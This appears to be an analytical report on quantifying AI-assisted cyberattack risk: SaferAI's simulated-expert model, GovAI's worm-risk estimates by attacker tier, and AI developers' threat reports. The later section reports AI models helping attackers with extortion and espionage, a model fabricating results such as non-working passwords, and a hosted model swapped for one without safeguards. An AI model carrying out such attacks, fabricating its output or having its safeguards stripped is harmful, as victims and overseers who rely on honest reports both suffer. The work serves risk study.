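Multiplying best guesses gives a single total but doesn't show how uncertain it is. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how likely different totals are if the experts' beliefs are right. Murray and colleagues used 100,000 draws. Each draw took all its values from a single expert, so one expert's high guess for the number of gangs was never combined with another's low guess for attempts.

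The detailed figures they published for the AI-assisted version of this scenario come from the simulated experts. The table gives the most likely values of some inputs, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Input | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
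| Breaking in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8m) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5m) |

The most likely total with the AI of late 2025 is $103 million a year, which isn't directly comparable to the $102 million baseline. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

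The baseline calculation multiplies the most likely values without AI. Doing the same with the values for attacks that use AI gives about $258 million, or 2.5 times the baseline. For an AI that solves both benchmarks, the result is about $590 million, nearly six times the baseline. This comparison is only rough, because multiplying the most likely value of each factor does not generally give the most likely total. Murray and colleagues call combining such values across experts and factors statistically unsound.

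In the simulation, the total with late-2025 AI ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. The ratio of the total with AI to the total without it may be more certain than either total, because an error in the starting number of gangs affects both.

All the estimates with AI assume that attackers have full use of the model and that defenders do not improve. Good safeguards on the model or better defences would lower the estimates. But the "AI of late 2025" is now a year old, and its successors are much more capable.

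### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

The AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced expected damage in the other two, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

Part of the fall probably came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Where the baseline had a wide, lopsided range, they often replaced it with a narrower and more even one, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI's simulation uses this formula:

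**average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6**

Suppose the most likely number of gangs is 10. Narrowing the limits from 1 and 40 to 5 and 15 lowers the average from 13.5 to 10. Expected damage would then drop by a quarter, even though nobody had suggested that AI reduces the number of gangs.

Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of weaker or stronger attackers gaining more. The biggest increase was for OC1 phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personal emails. No single factor explained the increases in every case, but attempts per actor was never the main one. The simulated experts thought gangs that made more attempts would also run a greater risk of arrest.

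The nine scenarios are poorly suited to comparing tiers, because the attack and the target change along with the attacker. If AI helps OC1 phishing more than OC5 espionage, the reason could be that AI is better at writing emails than at breaking into a weapons company. The two ransomware scenarios share a tier and a method, yet expected damage rose for small targets and fell for large ones. A better test would change only the attacker. Until someone runs one, the lack of a pattern across tiers is weak evidence that the tiers gain equally.

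### Experts disagree most about how many attackers there are

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, but their disagreement about probabilities did not. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expert who starts from a 60% chance of breaking in cannot double it, but could multiply the number of gangs by ten.

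The experts also disagreed about what limits the number of gangs. Some thought technical skill was not the main barrier to becoming an affiliate. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit, and AI does not help with that. Others expected new gangs to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The counterargument was that victims pay gangs with a known name, which a new gang lacks. On the number of attempts, some experts stressed how much work AI could automate, while others doubted that gangs would want the attention.

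A distribution over tiers is calculated from these quantities. Suppose everyone agrees that a second group of attackers makes 2,000 attempts a year. Ten ransomware gangs making 200 attempts each would then account for half of all attempts. One gang would account for 9%, and forty gangs for 80%. All three numbers of gangs lie within SaferAI's baseline range, so the model can't be used to estimate even roughly what share of attempts these gangs make. Differences also multiply, so two experts who differ by a factor of two on each of the number of gangs, attempts per gang and damage per attack can differ by a factor of eight on total damage.

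Better counts alone would not make the estimate of total damage precise, because Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to its uncertainty. The chance of success, for example, is the product of the uncertain probabilities of many steps, and its simulated range for the AI of late 2025 is 0.4% to 15%.

Some experts also gave puzzling answers. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, a few such answers can noticeably change the results.

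### Simulated experts

On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, so they predicted a much smaller increase in total damage, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because five roles played by one model are less varied than nine people. If they were too cautious in the other eight scenarios as well, the published uplift for those scenarios is too low.

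In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise, along with an expert study of AI-assisted malware and one of sea-level rise, using panels of five experts simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study. Across the three, the panels agreed with the humans on most quantities, and the largest gaps were in open-ended counts and long-range projections. In the ransomware exercise, the written reasoning showed that one persistent gap came from an ambiguous question, which humans and models had read differently. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and asked again, the estimates became consistent. Some apparent disagreements about risk may therefore come from different readings of the question.

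They also tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. The two models' estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But this test covers only success rates, on which simulated and human experts had already agreed fairly well, and not the number of ransomware gangs, for which there is no known answer to check against.

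### Asking for the total directly

In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic argued that experts would probably give better estimates if they were simply shown an AI model and asked how much damage it would cause. An expert who estimates the total can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as imitators attracted by a very profitable attack, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. The critic added that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the risk model hides that disagreement because the modeller has already chosen how to combine them.

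SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack. Murray and colleagues concede part of the criticism in SaferAI's methodology paper. They write that dividing an attack into steps will miss some routes that an expert's overall judgement might have included. Experts can also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, they write, so the combined estimate may not describe any real attack. Putting the two kinds of question to separate panels would at least show how far apart the answers are.

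Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first, but those comparisons rest on the same estimates. Their better argument for publishing numbers is that readers can see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks 700 affiliates is too few can enter 1,400, which doubles the baseline to about $200 million. A critic can't do the same with a company policy that refers to "significant" uplift.

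## GovAI's estimate of worm risk by attacker tier

Halstead and Righetti estimated how likely each of five attacker tiers is to release, in a given year, a computer worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on large numbers of machines. Unlike SaferAI, they kept the attack the same for every tier. This is the fullest published attempt to assign a probability to every tier. They also put most of the same questions to cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, so there are three sets of estimates to compare.

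The worst worms of this kind, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared in 2017. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, and estimate the damage at roughly $1–4 billion and $10 billion respectively. They think either worm could have caused around $100 billion in damage with modest changes.

### Who would release a worm

The tiers are RAND's five categories, applied to actors. A state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. The counts in the table come from the survey. The other columns give each tier's willingness, meaning the chance that at least one member would release such a worm within a year if able.

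| Tier | Estimated number | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional individuals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Skilled groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Leading cyber states | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Top states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees about the tier of individuals, because among so many people someone would presumably release a worm. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their figures for the other three tiers.

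The widest disagreement is over skilled groups, which are mostly criminal. Halstead and Righetti chose 4% because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention and earns little. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about ten million machines and then hardly dared to use them. WannaCry's ransom addresses received only about $250,000. The tier also includes some terrorist organisations, which might not care about prosecution, though none is known to have released a major worm.

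The gap between 4% and 90% is even wider when converted to the chance that a single group is willing. If 500 groups decide independently, a 4% chance that at least one is willing means a chance of about 1 in 12,000 for each group, and a 90% chance means about 1 in 220.

### Who could build one

Halstead and Righetti split building a worm into two steps. The first is writing an "elite exploit", attack code that can take over widely used software without the victim doing anything. The second is building the rest of the worm, assuming the exploit is available. Each cell below gives the chance of completing the first step multiplied by the chance of completing the second, with a year of effort.

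| Tier | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% × 1% | 0% × 0% | 0% × 1% |
| Professional individuals | 0.1% × 8% | 0% × 0% | 0.5% × 7% |
| Skilled groups | 6% × 33% | 1% × 5% | 25% × 50% |
| Leading cyber states | 33% × 100% | 27% × 55% | 70% × 95% |
| Top states | 95% × 100% | 94% × 98% | 95% × 99% |

The evidence is strongest for the least and most capable attackers. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, usually to resell it to a government. If individuals could write them, there would be so many for sale that the price would collapse. The United States and its allies, among the most capable attackers, have written several. Attackers in between are harder to judge. North Korea seems to have the money and staff, but in 2017 it used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which may mean it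 had none of its own.

Halstead and Righetti describe the disagreement about capability as relatively low. That is true for individuals and top states but not for skilled groups, where multiplying the two steps gives 0.05% for the experts and 12.5% for the superforecasters, a 250-fold difference. Halstead and Righetti's own figures are close to the survey's partly because they adjusted their estimates towards the respondents' where they found the evidence ambiguous.

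The year of effort fits awkwardly with RAND's two lowest tiers, which cover operations lasting only days or weeks. A hobbyist who works on a worm for twelve months is working far longer than the operations that define the tier, so respondents may have pictured quite different people.

### The chance that anyone attacks

For each tier, Halstead and Righetti multiply capability by willingness to get *p*, the chance that the tier carries out an attack that year. They then combine the five tiers:

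**chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)**

Each bracket is the chance that one tier does not attack, so their product is the chance that none does. Simply adding the five values of *p* would count a year twice if two tiers attacked in it. Putting the figures from the two tables into the formula gives:

| Tier | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
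|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional individuals | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Skilled groups | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Leading cyber states | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Top states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| **At least one attack** | **4.2%** | **38%** | **26%** |

These figures are products of single best guesses. Halstead and Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the whole range of each estimate, so their published results differ somewhat. A rough check is the historical rate: there were two such attacks between 2009 and 2025, which they convert to about 13% a year. Their own inputs give about a third of that rate, and the experts' inputs about three times as much.

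The three columns also differ on where an attack would come from. Top states account for about two-thirds of the sum of the five probabilities in the authors' column and four-fifths in the experts'. In the superforecasters' column they account for only a sixth, and most of the rest is split almost evenly between leading cyber states and skilled groups. Halstead and Righetti report a similar disagreement in their simulation. Any distribution over tiers taken from this study would therefore depend on whose estimates are used.

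The formula assumes that the tiers act independently, which the events of 2017 contradict. A single leak of American hacking tools supplied both North Korea and Russia, which are in different tiers, and both released worms within about ten weeks. Weaker attackers can get tools from stronger ones by buying them, stealing them or waiting for a leak. Many survey respondents worried that sophisticated attackers would steal an AI model's weights, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. The formula has no separate term for such transfers, so anyone using it would have to include the possibility in each tier's capability.

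Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability by the damage from one attack to get the expected damage in dollars. They count only the first major attack, because it could affect later ones by prompting better security or inspiring imitators. Their discussion of damage gives a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but their calculation for survey respondents uses $1 billion to $150 billion.

### What AI would add

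In the AI scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best models enable 25% of professional individuals to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The models have no safeguards, and anyone can download them. The calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. Within each set of estimates, the top of the 90% range for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

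A simplified version of the calculation changes only the professional individuals tier to show what that increase depends on.

| Assumption | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |
| 25% exploit capability, rest of the worm as hard as before | 5.8% | 38% | 27% |
| 25% exploit capability, AI also builds the rest | 25% | 51% | 44% |

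If AI helps only with the exploit, GovAI's estimate of the probability of an attack rises very little, because most professionals still cannot build the rest of the worm. The median expert thought none of them could, which would leave the probability unchanged. If AI removes that obstacle too, GovAI's estimate rises about sixfold. At $10 billion of damage per attack, help with the exploit alone adds about $160 million a year to the estimated damage, and help with both adds about $2 billion.

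Halstead and Righetti think that a model able to write elite exploits would probably also be good at the other steps, since they all depend on general coding ability. The historical evidence is mixed. After the 2017 leak, anyone could get elite exploits for free, yet no individual is known to have released a destructive worm with them before most machines had been patched. But someone of unknown skill built a comparable worm, EternalRocks, within about a month. It had no destructive payload, and its creator shut it down after the press noticed.

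The simplified table leaves out help for defenders and gains to other tiers, which some respondents expected. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to favour attackers for the first weeks or months, while users are installing patches, but consider the longer-term effect unclear. Their estimate excludes worms that adapt as they spread, although researchers have built one in an isolated test environment, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

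### When a quarter of a tier is capable

The AI scenario concerns a quarter of the people in a tier, but in the model everyone in a tier is equally capable. Halstead and Righetti assume this "for ease of analysis" and note that the question then becomes whether the whole tier can do the job. A capability of 25% therefore means a 25% chance that every professional can write an elite exploit and a 75% chance that none can.

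The difference matters whenever more than one member is willing. Suppose ten members of a tier are willing, and each has a 25% chance of being capable. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten lack the ability is 0.75^10, or about 6%, so the probability that at least one is both willing and capable is about 94%. If all ten are capable or incapable together, that probability is 25%, and it stays 25% even with ten thousand willing members.

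The same correction applies to the survey's figures. If many professionals each decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing implies an average of 1.9 willing people. If a quarter of them are capable, the average number who are both willing and capable is 0.47, and the chance of at least one is 38%. Multiplying 85% by 25%, as the model does, gives 21%. For the superforecasters' 99%, the corrected figure is 68% instead of 25%. The correction raises the authors' 25% in the last row of the table to 40%, and the superforecasters' 44% to 76%.

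The model gives almost the same result whether the chance that at least one person is willing is 99% or 99.99%. But the second implies twice as many willing people, and would raise the corrected figure from 68% to 90%. The survey asked only whether at least one person is willing, so it didn't measure how many are, which matters most once AI makes many people capable.

In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti suggested a separate term for the number of actors. That would help, but the calculation also needs to include the share of the tier's members who are willing to release a worm, and whether they are more or less capable than the rest. North Korea dominates the discussion of leading cyber states because it has already released a worm and has little internet infrastructure of its own to damage. If it were the only willing state in its tier, the tier's risk would depend almost entirely on North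 Korea's ability rather than that of a randomly chosen member.

Treating a tier as a single unit is reasonable when the main uncertainty affects everyone in it the same way. Before anyone has tested a new model, for example, it may be unclear whether it can write an elite exploit for any user. The AI scenario removes much of that uncertainty by starting from a study in which a quarter of professionals succeed.

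### Seventeen worms

The willingness estimates draw on a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007 and 2008, and two in 2017. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight to individuals (five of them tentatively), three to skilled groups, and one to each of the two state tiers. They could not place the other four.

Only four of the 17 worms destroyed data. Most of the early ones clogged networks, sent spam or disabled security software, so they are indirect evidence that their creators would have released something more destructive. The list also includes only worms that a public source claimed had caused more than $800 million in damage, and many of those claims are unreliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti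 therefore use the list to assess the trend and who was willing to release worms, and make their own estimates of damage.

Top states have carried out one recorded attack in 26 years, or about 4% a year. That is a sensible central estimate, but a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. If the yearly chance was constant, the 90% confidence interval from this record alone runs from about 0.2% to 17%. Halstead and Righetti give a range of 1% to 5%, so most of the extra precision has to come from their judgement about what states want. They argue, for example, that top states have little reason to release such a worm outside wartime, and that the damage NotPetya did to Russian companies may have deterred Russia.

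GovAI infers an upper bound of 8% a year for leading cyber states because they launched no attacks between 1998 and 2009, when even individuals could release major worms. Twelve years without an attack don't justify so low a bound, since a tier with a 20% chance of attacking each year would still have about a 7% chance of launching no attacks in that time.

One of their arguments estimates the attack rate of skilled groups from the number of actors. They assume that individuals outnumber groups by ten or a hundred to one and that both are equally likely to be willing, so they scale down the individuals' attack rate to get between 2% and 17% a year for groups. But by the survey's counts, individuals outnumber groups by at least a thousand to one. With that ratio, the same argument would give well under 1%, even further from the survey respondents' estimates of 60% and 90%.

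### Four experts and thirteen forecasters

Halstead and Righetti call the survey a pilot. They invited 33 people, choosing experts who were available and easy to reach, and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025. The willingness and capability figures in the tables come from the second round, in December and January, which had thirteen superforecasters but only four experts.

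A median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so replacing one expert could have changed it substantially. For every tier, individual estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to over 60%. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, which avoided steering them towards particular numbers. They had no chance to discuss their answers, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or understood the questions differently. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study.

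In the first round, experts and superforecasters also estimated the overall risk directly, which tests the objection that dividing a risk into factors distorts it. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12% without further AI progress and 41% in the AI scenario. The superforecasters' medians were about 5% and 15%. The estimates without further AI progress are well below the 38% and 26% in the earlier table, though part of the gap must come from attacks that cause less than $10 billion of damage.

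Respondents gave much larger estimates when asked about the damage from all such worms in 2026. The median expert expected $15 billion without further AI progress and $67 billion with it, while the median superforecaster expected $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates without further progress implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Very small chances of enormous losses may explain much of the difference, and few people can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. The median respondents gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 trillion adds $5 billion a year to the expected total.

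The two ways of asking agree more closely on the effect of AI. The answers to both direct questions imply that the scenario multiplies the risk by roughly three to five. As in SaferAI's study, this ratio may be more reliable than either of the totals it is calculated from.

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the level in the scenario. The study's summary gives a median of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now appear conservative. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote working exploits 181 times in a test where an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of that ability, without safeguards, would meet their threshold. A wrong date does not make the conditional estimate wrong, because that estimate assumes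 the capability has arrived, but it is a reason to doubt the panel's judgement of what attackers could do with that capability.

### The case for publishing the numbers

Halstead and Righetti accept that a number can make a guess look more certain than it is, and that readers tend to give numbers too much weight. But they argue that the main alternative, unquantified judgement, also has biases, and that these are harder to see. Like SaferAI, they value numbers that others can dispute, and they think even a rough idea of whether a risk is closer to $100 million or $10 billion a year can help a company decide how much to spend on reducing it. They publish wide ranges to discourage readers from relying on the exact figures.

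The estimates for skilled groups support this argument. If three people had described such groups as "unlikely", "fairly likely" and "very likely" to release a worm, few readers would have guessed that their estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty. The disagreement has a limited effect on the total as long as few groups can build a worm. If AI made every group capable, the tier's yearly chance of attacking would be 4% by one estimate and 90% by another.

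The approximate size of the risk is less useful for choosing a remedy. Respondents generally thought that model safeguards would mainly hinder individuals, since more sophisticated attackers could get round them. In the version of the AI scenario where AI also builds the rest of the worm, professional individuals account for 83% of the summed tier probabilities in the authors' estimates, 47% in the superforecasters' and 34% in the experts'. A company could therefore accept that the risk runs to billions of dollars a year and still not know whether safeguards would remove most of it or only a third.

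## What recorded attacks reveal about who attacks

SaferAI and GovAI had to ask experts how many attackers each tier contains and how likely they are to attack. Sorting every known attack by tier would avoid some of that guesswork by giving a distribution over tiers directly. The closest thing to a record of AI-assisted attacks is the *threat reports* that AI developers publish about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports describe in detail what attackers do with AI, but contain very little about how common each kind of attacker is.

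### An extortionist and an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak points, helped break into networks, sorted the stolen data and analysed victims' finances to set the demands. Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. The case study explains the financial motive in detail, but not how investigators knew that the criminal acted alone.

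The same report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude. Sorting attackers by sponsor would put these operatives in a state tier, even though their own skill would place them close to the bottom.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more ambitious operation, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also fabricated some results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to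 check its output.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). In its own account, Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated but does not give the evidence linking it to the state. The group relied mostly on free, widely available security tools, so an investigator who saw only the tools might have put it in a lower tier.

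### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking section describes six groups.

| Attacker | Evidence about identity | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operators | Language, methods and targets; a match with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard | Maintained attack tools, ran phishing campaigns, organised stolen data |
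| Suspected affiliates of the data-theft gang ShinyHunters | Shared methods and aims | Found exposed credentials, explored networks, extracted data |
| Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | Language and personal details; an interest in material useful to the state | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| Russian-speaking criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days | Language and earlier extortion attempts | Looked for weaknesses in many targets at once |
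| Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking fraudsters | Language and a business selling fake access to Claude | Served as bait, since the fraudsters wanted customers' AI accounts |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Language and political targets | Wrote attack code and built a search engine for stolen personal data |

The Changsha group is hard to place in any tier. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. The group scanned foreign government networks and collected military documents, which suggests a state client, but the victims of its hands-on break-ins were all in China. States account for two of the six cases if this group worked for a state, and one if it did not.

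OpenAI's investigators rely on similar clues. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked the accounts of Russian-speaking malware developers to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. OpenAI (2025) connected other accounts, which used AI for phishing and scripting, to the needs of Chinese intelligence because of the users' language, their interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and an overlap with groups that security companies already tracked. For a set of Korean-language accounts, *Cyber Operation* (2025) pointed to an overlap with another company's report. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a careful attacker could fake the language and the choice of targets, and one company's mistake could spread to others that rely on its reports.

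Even a correct guess about an attacker's country may not be enough to determine the attacker's capability tier. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and probably operated from China. One was probably a team at a private company working for provincial governments. The other used vocabulary typical of the Chinese police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution it belonged to.

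Google's investigators also study break-ins at other companies, so they sometimes find attackers who used someone else's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using an unreported software flaw. Google is highly confident that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not think they used its model, Gemini. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods but were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models.

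By November, attackers were increasingly using systems in which several AI agents work together, according to the latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

### Why nobody can simply count the cases

Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical. The share of cases attributed to states, one or two in six, therefore reflects that selection. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but these included scams and propaganda as well as hacking. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described its cases by likely country of origin, which is a poor substitute for capability tier because one country can contain amateurs, gangs and spies.

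Guru and colleagues analyzed real attacks using a much larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is also selective, because they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

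One attacker can also use many accounts, so the number of accounts is not the number of attackers. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, about six times as many as the 832 accounts in the whole sample.

Each developer sees only what happens on its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Two companies could therefore both count the same operation, or both miss it because each sees only a part that looks harmless. Neither would see an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers, and OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises this approach. Many people in the industry think openly downloadable models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones, according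 to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), so attackers who want privacy give up little capability by using them.

Some attackers on a developer's own systems are also hard to recognise. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month through access stolen from paying customers, so the activity looked like theirs. Because of such delays in detection, counts for the most recent months will usually be too low, and the shortfall is probably greatest for the attackers who are best at hiding.

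### Correcting for attacks that nobody detects

If investigators knew what fraction of each tier's operations they detect, they could correct the count:

**estimated operations = detected operations ÷ chance of detecting each one**

Suppose defenders detect 90% of amateur operations and 10% of state operations, and have found 90 amateur operations and two state ones. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives estimated totals of 100 amateur operations and 20 state operations. State operations are therefore 2 of the 92 detected, or about 2%, but 20 of the estimated 120, or about 17%.

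The answer depends heavily on the detection rate for states, which is the number investigators are least likely to know. The table changes only that rate in the example.

| State operations detected | Estimated state operations | State share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 2% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 200 | 67% |

The lower rows are plausible for public records, since RAND's experts said that the "vast majority" of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. But "vast majority" could mean 90% or 99%, and the state share in the example is 17% if 90% stayed secret and 67% if 99% did.

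Two detections are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 10% detection rate were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2 to 72 state operations, or a state share of 2% to 42%. The correction also magnifies mistakes in attribution. If three of the 90 supposed amateurs were really working for a state, the estimates would become about 97 amateur and 50 state operations, and the state share would double to 34%.

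The threat reports do not include the detection rates needed for this correction. A company could estimate how often it detects amateurs by paying testers to imitate them and counting how many it catches, but it could not realistically imitate a state's best operations.

Another approach is to compare two independent lists, as ecologists do to count wild animals. Suppose one company finds 20 state operations, another finds 10, and five appear on both lists. The first company found half of the second's operations, which suggests that it catches about half of all operations and that the total is about 40. Real lists do overlap. For example, Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic traced to the Russian espionage group. But companies share tips, which increases the overlap, and an operation that is hard for one company to detect is probably hard for the other too.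 Both problems make the estimated total too low.

### Leaked, stolen and copied models

The public record for model weights is much thinner. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so we can learn little from either leak about who could break into a well-defended company.

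None of Anthropic's six hacking cases from 2026 involved stolen weights. The closest was the attack on about thirty AI companies, whose organisers tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. They were after money and had previously attacked hotel booking sites, so at least one criminal group has been willing to target an unreleased model.

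*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes another case from 2026, which involved weights but no theft of secrets. In November, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model hosted by the company Prime Intellect with a modified version of publicly available weights that refused almost no requests. The replacement stayed in place for 53 hours. An intruder with that much control over a server holding secret weights might have been able to copy them.

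Attackers are known to have copied models' abilities far more often than they have stolen weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This is normal when the owner agrees, but Anthropic reported that seven Chinese AI companies had secretly done it to Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same period, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it named. Google reported more attempts to copy its own models in February, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

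Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without its safeguards, though it does not produce an exact copy of the weights. It fits poorly into RAND's categories because the companies have far more money and staff than a crime syndicate, yet they got what they wanted by querying the model, without breaking into the developer's systems. Counting these campaigns as attempts to steal weights would make well-funded companies look like the main thieves, but excluding them would leave out a common way of getting much of the same benefit.

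Few thefts are known, which may be because thefts are rare, thieves go unnoticed, or victims keep quiet. If each theft had a 10% chance of being detected, there would still be about a 5% chance of detecting none of 28 thefts. Many criminals may also have no need for the weights. Anthropic found that some groups now concentrate on stealing customers' access to AI models, which they can use or sell at once without buying any hardware. A state that wants to use a model in secret would still have a reason to steal the weights.

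### When one person does a team's work

All these corrections assume that each attacker belongs to a definite tier. Anthropic now thinks that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and that criminals and states differ mainly in what they want. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google.

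The hacktivist is the best example of an attacker whose results a label based on staff and money would not have predicted. Working alone, this person targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14, partly by exploiting an undocumented flaw. The state-sponsored group of 2025 targeted about 30 and got into a handful, though the comparison is unfair because the group chose harder targets and had an older model.

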